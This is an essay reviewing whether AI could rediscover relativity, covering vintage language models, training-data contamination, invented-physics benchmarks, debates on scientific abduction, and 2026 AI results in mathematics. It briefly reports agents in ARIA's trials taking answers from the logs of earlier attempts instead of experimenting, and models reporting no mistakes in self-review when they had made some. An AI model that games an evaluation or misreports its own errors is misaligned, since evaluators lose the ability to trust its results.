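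Einstein derived the same square root by assuming that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at constant velocity and that everyone measures the same speed of light. These assumptions imply that observers in relative motion disagree about lengths and times, and the theory doesn't need an ether.

The finished form of Lorentz's theory keeps the ether but makes the same predictions as special relativity. An AI that continued Lorentz's work could write down equations formally equivalent to those of special relativity, and a committee that compared only the equations would have to pass the AI under the protocol. But the AI would have missed the new understanding of space and time that made relativity a paradigm shift.

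Hassabis's cutoff of 1911 gives the AI far more to work with, because the permitted texts would include Einstein's special relativity and his equivalence principle, which he first proposed in 1907. In Newton's physics, a body falls with acceleration (m_g/m_i)g, where m_g determines how strongly gravity pulls on it and m_i how strongly it resists being accelerated. All bodies fall alike because the two masses are equal, but Newton's theory doesn't explain why they should be. Einstein started from that coincidence. A person in a freely falling box feels no gravity, while a person in a box accelerating through empty space feels something just like it. No experiment inside a small box can distinguish gravity from acceleration.

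An AI that starts from the physics of 1911 would be finishing Einstein's theory. The fairest human comparison might be someone like the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, who read the same papers and arrived at a different theory of gravity.

The other famous clue was Mercury. Its elliptical orbit slowly turns, and after astronomers had allowed for the pull of the other planets, about 43 arcseconds a century remained unexplained, a little over a hundredth of a degree. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) notes that they had known about the discrepancy for decades, and that Einstein's theory produced the number with nothing adjusted to fit. The extra turn per orbit is

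Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, a half the long axis of the orbit, and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. The planet completes some 415 orbits a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

Mercury's orbit can also be explained without general relativity. Changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to about 2.00000016 would produce the same anomalous turn in the orbit. An AI that made this change would have explained the anomaly without learning anything about space and time. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses general relativity as his example of a discovery made when observations were scarce.

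### How a prompt gives the answer away

It is easy now to list Einstein's starting points. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, names the constant speed of light, Maxwell's electrodynamics, the equivalence principle and Mercury's orbit. The list is accurate, and all four items were available in 1911, but nobody then knew to single them out. If physicists had a hundred results that might have deserved attention, there would be about 3.9 million ways to choose four of them, so a prompt that contains the right four leaves the AI with much less to discover.

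Hindsight can also distort accounts of which problems puzzled physicists at the time. In 1900 Lord Kelvin described two clouds over physics. One was the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and the other was the specific heat of gases whose molecules contain several atoms. Many later accounts replace the second with the radiation given off by hot bodies, a problem now famous because its solution led Max Planck to the first quantum theory. A tester who wrote a prompt from one of those accounts would include the radiation problem instead of the one Kelvin described.

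Benrimoh and colleagues warn against an accidental "guiding hand", but their own example for special relativity has one. They suggest asking the AI to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. No experimenter had observed this by 1905. It follows from Einstein's theory and was first directly confirmed in 1938. An AI asked to explain it would already know to look at time.

Earlier attempts at rediscovery had the same weakness. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) points out that the people who build such systems know what they are looking for and may unintentionally represent the data in a way that makes it easier to find. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system that recovered Newton's second law and the law of gravitation from experimental data without any prior knowledge of physics, but its designers still gave it a special language for writing its concepts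 and laws.

A neutral prompt for relativity may be impossible, because even a request to explain the behaviour of light points the AI to the part of physics that has a problem. According to Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, the skill that AI most lacks in physics is posing the right questions or inventing the right principles. To test that skill, the committee would have to give the AI all the literature available in 1905 and let it decide for itself what was wrong.

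### Too little to read

Telling a powerful modern model to answer as if the year were 1905 doesn't work reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that later knowledge still influences the answers, especially where that knowledge is indirectly connected to the question. Researchers have therefore begun to train vintage models, which are language models that learn only from texts written before a chosen year.

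Talkie was the largest vintage model that its makers knew of in April 2026. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training its 13 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of mostly English text from before 1931. They mention Hassabis's question as one that vintage models might answer, but talkie can't answer it, because physicists had been writing about relativity for 25 years by 1930. Levine and colleagues chose the cutoff date because of American copyright law. They suggest testing whether the model can arrive at later ideas instead, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

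Other models have training data that ends early enough for this test. Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis project includes GPT-1900, which was trained on books and newspapers from before 1900. In *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, Willison (2026) describes another model as weak. Trip Venturella trained it on 28,035 British books with about 2.93 billion tokens, roughly a ninetieth of what talkie had. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, whose cutoff falls after special relativity but before general relativity.

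| Model | Training text | What it could still discover |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | British books, 1837 to 1899 | Special and general relativity |
| GPT-1900 | English-language books and newspapers before 1900 | Special and general relativity |
| TypewriterLM | Historical text up to 1913 | General relativity |
| talkie | Mostly English text before 1931 | Neither |

Talkie's programming results suggest how far these models are from theoretical physics. Levine and colleagues showed it examples of programs in Python, a language invented some sixty years after its cutoff, and it solved a few new problems when given 100 attempts at each. In the best case, given a program that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. They reasonably take this as a sign that it grasped inverse functions, but every correct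 answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. The model trained on old texts was weaker. About half the gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have understood, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

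Poor text quality probably causes part of the remaining gap. Text from before 1931 has to be scanned from paper, and conventional scanning software makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, a model trained on such scans achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Scanning errors are likely to do more damage in physics than in fiction, because a reader can't guess a missing exponent the way they can guess a garbled word.

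The choice of texts also matters. Einstein wrote his papers in German, as did many of the physicists he read, so a model trained on English would miss much of the argument. Hla's collection contains many newspapers, such as the *Wichita Daily Eagle* and the *St. Paul Daily Globe*, which printed little about electrodynamics.

Scanning more historical text will help, but the supply is fixed. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That estimate includes text up to 1930, so a collection that stops in 1905 or 1911 would be smaller.

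This is why a failure is such weak evidence that AI cannot rediscover relativity. Suppose a vintage model of that size would fail 99 times in 100 even if a much stronger AI with the same knowledge could succeed. If no AI could ever succeed, the vintage model would fail every time. A failure is then only about 1 per cent more likely if the task is impossible for AI than if it is possible. Besides reading books, Einstein also had teachers and friends to argue with, and a lifetime of watching objects move and fall.

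### Later knowledge gets in

A pass would be far more interesting, and the first question would be whether the AI had read the answer somewhere. Contamination means that training data or prompts contain knowledge that gives the answer away. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains how it happens. A 1925 book may carry a preface from a 1960 edition, a library may record the wrong date, or an editor may add footnotes decades later.

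Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch such texts, yet an earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. The full model can also give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Very little modern text is enough to cause this. If one token in a million came from after the cutoff, talkie would have been trained on 260,000 modern tokens, about two or three books' worth, and one popular book on physics would be enough to spoil the Einstein test.

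Hla designed the filter with this danger in mind. It rejects any document that contains an unmistakably modern term such as "photon" or "spacetime", or that refers explicitly to years after 1900 at least five times. It also rejects documents that combine three or more suspicious words, such as "quantum", "nuclear" and "radiation". But a modern preface that explains in everyday language that moving clocks run slow can pass all these checks. The last rule may also remove genuine nineteenth-century physics, since scientists wrote about radiation long before 1900. A stricter filter would make it more credible that the model had not been trained on modern physics, but it would also remove more of the physics Einstein knew.

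Researchers can look for leaks by measuring a model's surprise at a text, meaning how low a probability it assigns to each piece. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise was higher for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s. TypewriterLM's developers ran a similar test with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and also asked the model questions about them. A correct answer about an event after 1913 suggests a leak, but even a correct answer about an earlier event may come from a modern history book.

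A model's rising surprise at accounts of later events is weak evidence that its training data has a clean cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese texts up to 1840 on year-by-year histories covering both sides of that date. Surprise rose after 1840, as hoped. But it also rose in models of older Chinese text that had no such cutoff, including one whose training data contained the history used in the test. Something other than ignorance of later events must have contributed to the rise, such as a change in the subject or style of the histories.

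Modern knowledge can reach a vintage model even if the texts it learns from contain none. A newly trained language model only continues text, and it needs further training to answer questions. For talkie, Levine and colleagues took examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but they then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score its answers. They concede that this makes talkie's behaviour less authentic, and an earlier version wrote in lists like a web article after this training. The problem would be more serious in an Einstein test. If the scoring model was trained on relativity and gives higher scores to answers that sound right, it could push the vintage model towards Einstein's ideas without showing it any of his writing.

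A committee could never read hundreds of billions of tokens to confirm that relativity was absent, but it could train a control model in the same way on texts that stop in 1850, before Maxwell published his equations. If the control also produced special relativity, the theory had almost certainly leaked into the training texts. If only the 1905 model did, the case for a real rediscovery would be much stronger, though still not conclusive.

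### Recent problems and invented worlds

Wolf suggested using discoveries too recent for the model to know. This avoids the shortage of text, because a modern model can be trained on everything up to last year. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) tried something like this with 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. An AI rewrote each paper's abstract as a problem statement without the solution. Language models then had to propose a method from memory and revise it in response to criticism from other models. Their training data ended before the conference's submission deadline.

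According to an AI judge, the proposals addressed the problem in over 70 per cent of cases but matched the published method in fewer than 19 per cent. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were solving the problems rather than remembering the answers. Twenty researchers also compared AI proposals with published ones for newer papers, without knowing which was which. Where they had a preference, they thought the AI's proposal was better at solving the problem 73.5 per cent of the time.

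These scores are for written proposals, many of which might fail if built, and the AI judge was one of the models that had helped write them. The models did badly on problems whose solution required an analogy from a different field, and this is the finding most relevant to relativity. Einstein needed such a step when he used the mathematics of curved surfaces to describe gravity.

An earlier version of the study by Mishra and colleagues was closer to the Einstein test. It recast landmark discoveries as puzzles and removed the technical vocabulary. But a model trained on many explanations of relativity can probably recognise a puzzle about two observers and a flash of light, even if they are renamed.

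Another way to avoid recall is to invent a world whose laws appear in no textbook. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposed having an AI find the laws of motion inside the computer game Minecraft, although players have described online in detail how things fall there. Zhang went further and made up the physics. In his simplest world, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so F = mv replaces Newton's F = ma. A block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops the moment they let go.

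Zhang gave three models twelve observations of this world in everyday language and asked for the smallest set of rules that would explain them. The models could not use words such as "mass" or "acceleration", even to deny that they applied. In separate sessions, each model then restated its rules precisely, predicted what would happen in new situations, and checked its own work for mistakes. Two AI judges marked the work using criteria Zhang had set in advance, and a person settled their disagreements if there were too many.

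Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five attempts, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. The total of 6 out of 15 understates how well the models did on the physics. GPT-5.5 got the physics right every time, but failed three attempts because its rules were redundant or badly organised. On physics alone, the three models would have passed 9 of 15. In four of its five attempts, Gemini reintroduced F = ma after reading observations that plainly contradicted it.

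The models also passed 6 of 15 attempts in a world that follows Aristotle's physics, where heavy things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. They passed none in the hardest world, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 per cent a second. In that world they nearly always predicted the right direction of change, but often calculated the amount with formulas from real physics. In each world, models that had made a mistake reported none at least two-thirds of the time when they reviewed their own work.

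Zhang's models had to work with the observations he gave them. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a system called Albert that chooses its own experiments. Albert had up to 24 hours to find about five hidden laws in each of five virtual worlds, using three to six instruments. In the chemistry world, it found all five laws with GPT-5.5 as its language model and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the physics, ecology and genetics worlds, it found at most three of the five with either model.

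ARIA reports rapid improvement over six months, but its scoring is generous. It counts the best of three runs and doesn't penalise wrong laws. A model that found every law in only 30 per cent of its runs would get a perfect score about 66 per cent of the time. In early trials, answers leaked even though the laws were new, because some agents looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. ARIA then blocked their access to the logs.

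Invented worlds solve the problem of size, since researchers can test the strongest models available, but they only partly solve contamination. The laws may be new as a set even though each resembles a familiar one. For example, something close to F = mv holds for an object pushed through thick syrup, where speed depends on how hard one pushes, and biologists use the same idea to explain how bacteria swim. Aristotle's physics also appears in countless textbooks, usually as an example of a mistaken theory. ARIA keeps its laws secret so that they don't end up in training data, but it worries that if AI models help build the worlds, the models may build ones that suit them.

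Hindsight also remains a problem. Zhang wrote his twelve observations knowing the law they were meant to reveal, so every one was relevant. ARIA's agents have to decide what to measure, which is an improvement, but they know that a handful of laws exist and that their few instruments are enough to study them. Einstein had no such guarantee, and he could not know whether Mercury's orbit called for a new theory of gravity or an undiscovered planet. Astronomers had correctly explained a similar anomaly in Uranus's orbit by proposing an undiscovered planet.

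Still, invented worlds test whether a model can give up a theory that nearly everything it has read supports. Einstein had to do this, and no vintage model has yet shown that it can. Modern models know Newton's laws at least as thoroughly as any physicist of 1905 did. Gemini failed to abandon those laws when it returned to F = ma. A shortage of text can't explain this, since the model was large, and neither can a leak, since the answer was not in the prompt. GPT-5.5 abandoned them all five times, but only after someone had chosen the observations that made it necessary.

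## Is there a step in theory making that language models cannot take?

In January 2026 Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that language models could do most of Einstein's work on gravity but not the step that began it. If he is right, scanning more old books or training a bigger model won't help an AI pass the Einstein test, because language models by their nature can't take that first step.

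He starts from a sketch in a letter from Einstein to his friend Maurice Solovine. E, at the bottom, stands for everything we experience through the senses, and A, at the top, stands for the axioms of a theory. Scientists deduce particular statements from the axioms and compare them with experience. No logical path leads from E to A, so Einstein drew that step as a jump.

Zahavy matches these steps to kinds of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. Deduction concludes that a handful of beans must be white because it came from a bag in which every bean is white. Induction concludes that the whole bag is white after several handfuls drawn from it are white. Abduction is inference to a new explanation, such as guessing that white beans on a table came from a nearby bag of white beans. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true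 premises.

According to Zahavy, language models have mastered induction and are improving quickly at deduction. He thinks a model that started with Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and might avoid Einstein's worst mistake. In 1913 Grossmann found the right mathematical object for describing curved spacetime, but he and Einstein discarded it because they wrongly believed it couldn't reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. A program that tried dropping each assumption in turn could have caught the error.

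Zahavy also accepts that models can do an everyday kind of abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* compares this to a doctor matching symptoms to a known disease. But Zahavy thinks models can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

One reason he gives is that machines learn from error. Suppose a system predicts f(x) where the observed value is y. A common measure of its total error is L = Σ(y − f(x))², and training adjusts each parameter θ in proportion to the slope

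∂L/∂θ = −2 Σ(y − f(x)) ∂f/∂θ

If the predictions match the observations, every term is close to zero and the system stays as it is. Newton's theory left very little error to learn from. Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds around the Sun in a century, and the unexplained 43 arcseconds are one part in 12.5 million. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. Zahavy expects a machine would also have patched Newton's theory instead of rethinking space and time.

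His other reason is that Einstein had a body. Einstein imagined what a falling person would feel, and Zahavy thinks Einstein recognised that gravity and acceleration were the same because they felt the same. Language models have only the words for these sensations. Zahavy proposes giving AI a world model, a physically consistent simulation in which it can act, for example by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift to see what happens.

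### An impossibility, or a description of 2026?

Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of the jump, but in his conclusion he says only that current ones couldn't have invented general relativity. He ran no experiment, and his premises don't establish that language models can't make the jump.

The premise about error applies to a system that predicts orbits, but a language model predicts text. The physics texts of 1905 are full of disputes about the ether, so to predict them a model has to learn what physicists were arguing about, no matter how well Newton's laws describe the planets.

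Einstein also had something like an error signal, a contradiction between two theories. In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark commissioned him to write a review of relativity, so he checked whether each branch of physics was compatible with it. Electrodynamics needed no changes and mechanics needed some. Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, was incompatible with a theory in which no influence travels faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find contradictions in the scientific literature much as software finds bugs in code. He rightly adds that finding a fault is different from repairing it. But the search for a new theory of gravity could have begun with finding a contradiction, which he thinks a machine can do.

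It is also doubtful that Einstein's idea depended on his having a body. In Newton's theory, an object falling near the ground obeys d²x/dt² = g. If we measure its position from a point that falls alongside it, x′ = x − ½gt², the equation becomes d²x′/dt² = 0, which describes an object with no force acting on it. So anyone could have shown with a line of algebra that falling objects behave as if gravity had vanished. Einstein went further and proposed that this holds for all of physics, including light. Imagining a fall may have suggested the idea to him, but he could not have learned how light behaves from the sensation of falling.

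*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) collects other objections. Zheng-Xin points out that Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. Feynman assumed that a massless particle, the graviton, carries gravity, and used special relativity and quantum field theory to work out the equations it must obey. He knew what answer he was looking for, and quantum field theory didn't exist in 1915. Still, his derivation shows that a discovery that first took a leap may later take mostly calculation. Farmer, another critic, agrees with Zahavy that most scientific abduction needs a body, but makes an exception for recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same. Einstein's identification of gravitational mass with inertial mass may be an example.

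Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h a new constant. Nobody can feel these units. Planck had already found a formula that fitted new measurements, and he introduced the units while trying to derive it. Balani and Panda are therefore wrong that he was escaping a prediction of infinite energy and had no data that pointed to the answer, but he is still a good example of a leap made without bodily sensation. They also suggest that a machine will abandon a rule only if its errors have harmful physical consequences, which is speculative.

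Einstein's rivals Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics of relativity without his new understanding of time. Poincaré had the equation for time in a moving frame, but according to Zahavy he called the result "fictitious time". Einstein kept the equation and said the result was simply time.

The mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on general relativity in the summer of 1915. By November Hilbert was so close to finding the theory's equations that Einstein submitted a paper a week for four weeks. Hilbert's progress supports Zahavy's view that others could have found the equations once Einstein had supplied the principles.

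One part of the jump is giving up an obvious answer. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested 14 models on this in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*. In their simplest puzzle, a model sees two sets with one element each and must supply a hidden set that links them. The obvious choice is another set with one element. The puzzle then limits the hidden set to at most three elements and requires it to have an operation that changes something, undoes itself when repeated and leaves the linking element alone. The only solution is a set of three elements in which the operation keeps the linking element in place and swaps the other two.

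On a family of longer puzzles like this, three of the models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all the experiments, models gave an obvious answer that violated the conditions in only one of 13,300 attempts. So these models can abandon their first idea when they have a reason to. But Shi and colleagues told the models which conditions to meet and what form the answer should take, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself what conditions a new theory of gravity should satisfy.

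### Physics history in reverse

Shalyt and colleagues also think AI lacks something Einstein had, but they are concerned about what researchers have been building AI to do. They don't think the missing thing is a body or even creativity, and they take the disproof of Erdős's conjecture as evidence that AI creativity has no fundamental limit.

They divide the history of physics into three broad stages. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating patterns, without a mathematical law. Kepler later found equations that described how the planets move but not why. Newton, Maxwell and Einstein then found principles from which such equations follow. AI seems to be going the other way. In the 1970s a program called BACON searched data for explicit equations, and later systems did the same with more computing power. The best-known recent successes, such as AlphaFold for the shapes of proteins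 and GraphCast for the weather, predict very accurately but don't produce equations that a scientist could read.

Scientists can question the assumptions of an explicit theory when it fails, but they may not learn which idea was wrong by retraining an opaque predictor. Asimov Press describes a model that trained on ten million simulated solar systems and predicted orbits accurately without learning anything resembling gravity. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that the predictive systems researchers tested formed a realistic model of a simulated world in the simplest cases, but that this ability faded quickly as the worlds became more complex.

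The historical comparison is loose, as Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge. Ptolemy thought his astronomy rested on principles, and Maxwell first derived his equations from imaginary vortices that he later discarded. They also attribute the reversal to practical incentives, since prediction brings practical benefits sooner than understanding does. The trend may already be changing, as their examples include formulas in particle physics that language models helped to find in 2026, well after AlphaFold. Some subjects may have no simple law to find, and Shalyt and colleagues leave open whether protein folding is one of them.

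Their case is stronger when they compare kinds of discovery. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. AI has produced new solutions and new equations, but as of July 2026 they knew of no new framework or principle from an AI.

### Good predictions, weak explanations

In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured prediction and insight separately. They worked with ten experts to turn 26 partly solved research problems from six fields into tasks for AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and experiments on their own. Each task begins with a puzzling observation, such as different models of turbulence predicting different power outputs for the same fusion reactor. The agent has up to four hours and 1,000 steps to experiment, usually in a simulator, and must then submit a mechanism that explains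 the observation, in words and as a program.

Geng and colleagues measured each program's predictive accuracy on data the agent had not seen. To measure insight, two AI judges answered 306 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mechanism explains why Antarctic ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. The judges also checked whether each mechanism was consistent with basic assumptions of its field. For comparison, Geng and colleagues scored the best mechanisms human researchers had found so far.

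| | Predictive accuracy (%) | Scientific insight (%) | Problems where the mechanism broke a basic assumption (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9 | 36.2 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7 | 26.9 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4 | 29.4 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9 | 25.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9 | 24.4 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 16 |
| Human scientists | 48.8 | 69.7 | 0 |

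Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that agents surpass human scientists at prediction, but on these averages even the best two agents are slightly behind the humans. The humans are far ahead on insight.

The comparison favours the humans, who had no four-hour limit. The experts also based some questions on what those researchers had already found, so an agent that discovered something else would get no credit. But the AI judges may have been generous to the agents. A fusion expert thought Fable 5.1's work on one problem was better than the other submissions they had reviewed, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

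A smaller experiment suggests that the agents were missing a sense of what needed explaining. Geng and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance on two problems, and the part of its overall score that came from insight rose by 32.5 percentage points on one and 15.8 on the other. Telling it only that a good mechanism should also be useful for future research added 10.0 and 7.9 points. Some of the larger gains came just from seeing the test questions early, but the model could still explain much more once it had them.

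The experts who read the experiment logs saw a similar weakness. In the fusion problem, Fable 5.1 noticed that one result might be an artefact of the simulation but didn't run the test that could have settled the question. This casts some doubt on Zahavy's remedy, because most of these agents had a simulated world to act in and still often failed to choose the most informative experiments. Their simulations were, however, far from the rich sensory world he has in mind.

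### When the data contradict a familiar law

Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, built pairs of simulated worlds to test whether an agent would give up a textbook law when the evidence contradicted it. One world in each pair follows the familiar law, and the other follows an altered version. In the altered gravity world, for example, the force weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. The agent, which runs on Claude Code, receives a table of observations with neutral variable names and reports the law it thinks produced them. A program checks separately whether that law predicts new data and whether it is the right law.

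The results are preliminary because Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials. Only two of those came from unaltered worlds, so there is no proper baseline for judging whether familiar laws misled the agent. In the 20 trials from altered worlds, the agent's law predicted well in eight and was correct in five, with only two trials in both groups.

In the world with altered drag, the resistance that slows a moving object, all five reported laws predicted well but only one was correct. In one trial, the agent's analysis suggested that drag grows with speed to the power 1.54, close to the true value of 1.6, but the agent reported the textbook value of 1 because it was simpler.

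With gravity, the pattern was reversed. The agent found the new exponent in four of five trials, but its predictions were good enough in only one, perhaps because small errors built up over many orbits. In one trial it rejected Newton's exponent because the orbit slowly turned, as Mercury's does. This was correct in Chauhan's world, but the same inference about Mercury would have led away from relativity. Changing an exponent is also a much smaller revision than relativity, which changed what we mean by time.

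As a remedy, Shalyt and colleagues propose training AI to pose questions and test them in simulations, which fits what happened when Fable 5.1 received the questions in advance. They also propose having AI look for simple theories. That is reasonable in general, but a preference for simplicity led Chauhan's agent to the wrong law of drag.

Another proposal is to give AI persistent "obsessions", because training on human approval tends to pull language models towards the consensus. Einstein persisted with relativity for a decade, but he also defended the wrong equations for two years. Persistence therefore helps only if a researcher can eventually tell that an idea has failed.

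The most original proposal is a tool that works like Lean in reverse. Lean cannot detect when its axioms need replacing, but this tool would let an AI propose temporary axioms, derive their consequences and revise them when they contradict the data or each other. If it worked, it would address Zahavy's point about error, because a contradiction between theories would give the system an error to correct even when every prediction was accurate. Nobody has yet shown that such a tool can find a new physical principle.

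### Is it all recombination?

A common objection is that AI only recombines what people have already thought. Zahavy says this of the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research from the first idea to the finished paper. Asimov Press gives more concrete examples. DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new materials, but most of them swapped one element for another in a known type of crystal. In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician combined simple concepts and seemed to rediscover prime numbers, but many of its discoveries were already implicit in how Lenat had written the program.

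Humans recombine ideas too, so if recombination can't produce new concepts, then Charles Darwin, Planck and Einstein didn't produce any. Darwin took the idea of competition for scarce resources from the economist Thomas Malthus and drew on the geology of Charles Lyell to arrive at natural selection, which neither of them had proposed. Planck borrowed the method of counting arrangements that he used for his energy units from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose approach he had distrusted. Einstein used a geometry of curved spaces that mathematicians had developed for their own purposes.

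The hard part is choosing which concepts to combine. With 10,000 concepts there are about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion groups of three, and nearly all are useless. Shalyt and colleagues think the scarce skill is judging which new ideas are worth working out, which is a large part of what people call research taste. Scientists rarely write down how they make these judgements, so a language model has little to learn from.

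It is also hard to show that an AI's idea is new. Mossel (2026) argues that claims of AI deriving new science are not properly scientific, partly because outsiders can't search the training data to see whether the idea was already there. The claim that AI only recombines existing ideas has the same problem, since outsiders can't search the data for those ideas either.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found in autumn 2026 is a useful test case. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. The classic argument relies on a property called multiplicity that is hard to find in the whole numbers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with replacing this property with a long chain of theta lifts, a step he expects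 to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Theta lifts are an established technique for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so others will want to check how he divides the credit. If his account is right, Claude combined a known technique with a known analogy and found a connection that generations of experts had missed. That is strong evidence against the idea that combining known ideas can produce only routine work.

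It is much weaker evidence against Zahavy. He limits his argument about embodied simulation to the physical sciences, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not change the axioms of mathematics. Alpöge also chose the problem, and NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle* reports him saying that he guided the work to the right setting before Claude began to outpace him. An AI would be a clear counterexample to Zahavy if it noticed for itself that two accepted physical theories conflict and proposed a new principle to reconcile them.

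## What have AI systems proved that mathematicians had not?

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, no language model had previously settled even a somewhat famous problem. Over the next six months, AI agents solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000, and OpenAI published hundreds of smaller results on a single day. On 20 November, Alpöge released his proof of the most famous problem in mathematics.

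### Points one unit apart

A row of n points spaced one unit apart contains n − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid of n points contains about 2n such pairs, because each inner point has four neighbours.

Erdős improved on this by counting longer distances in the grid and then shrinking it. On a grid of whole-number points, each inner point has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². At distance √1105 it has 32. If we shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1, a very large grid has about 16n unit distances. Larger grids allow distances at which each inner point has even more others, so the total grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

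The exact conjecture was that for every fixed δ > 0, the maximum number of pairs among n points eventually stays below n^(1+δ). To disprove it, the model had to find one δ and arrangements of more and more points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. Nobody could have found these by drawing, because with δ = 0.01, for example, n^(1+δ) exceeds 16n only once n passes 16^100, a 121-digit number.

Counting the ways to write a number as a sum of two squares is already number theory, and the model's construction uses more advanced tools from the same subject. The construction doesn't settle how fast the maximum grows. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984 that the maximum is at most a constant times n^(4/3), far more than any known construction achieves. Yang-Hui He treats the disproof as correct in his discussion of AI research, as do Shalyt and colleagues in theirs.

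### Two-thirds of the zeros

That summer Anthropic asked Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but the attempt led to a better partial result than mathematicians had managed.

The hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives an example that goes back to Gauss. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and Gauss's method predicts 78,627. About one number in ln t is prime near a large number t, which is roughly one in 14 near a million. Gauss's method therefore adds up 1/ln t for all t up to x to estimate how many primes there are up to x. Mathematicians write this estimate as li(x) and the true count as π(x).

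The estimate is 129 too high at a million. At ten billion it is about 3,104 too high, out of some 455 million primes. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis is true, then

|π(x) − li(x)| ≤ √x · ln x / (8π) for every x ≥ 2657

At ten billion this allows an error of about 91,600, nearly thirty times the actual one.

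A formula that Riemann published in 1859 connects the number of primes up to x to the zeta function. Each non-trivial zero β + iγ adds a wave to the smooth estimate, whose height grows roughly like x^β/γ. If every β is 1/2, as Riemann conjectured, each wave grows like √x. A single zero with β = 0.9 would add a wave that eventually became much larger than the others.

Computing more zeros can't rule this out. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions an online database of more than 103 billion non-trivial zeros, all of which have real part 1/2. But an exception with β = 0.9 and γ = 10^14 would be much higher up than the zeros in the database. Its wave would stay below √x until x reached about 10^35, so nobody would notice it in any count of primes a computer has made.

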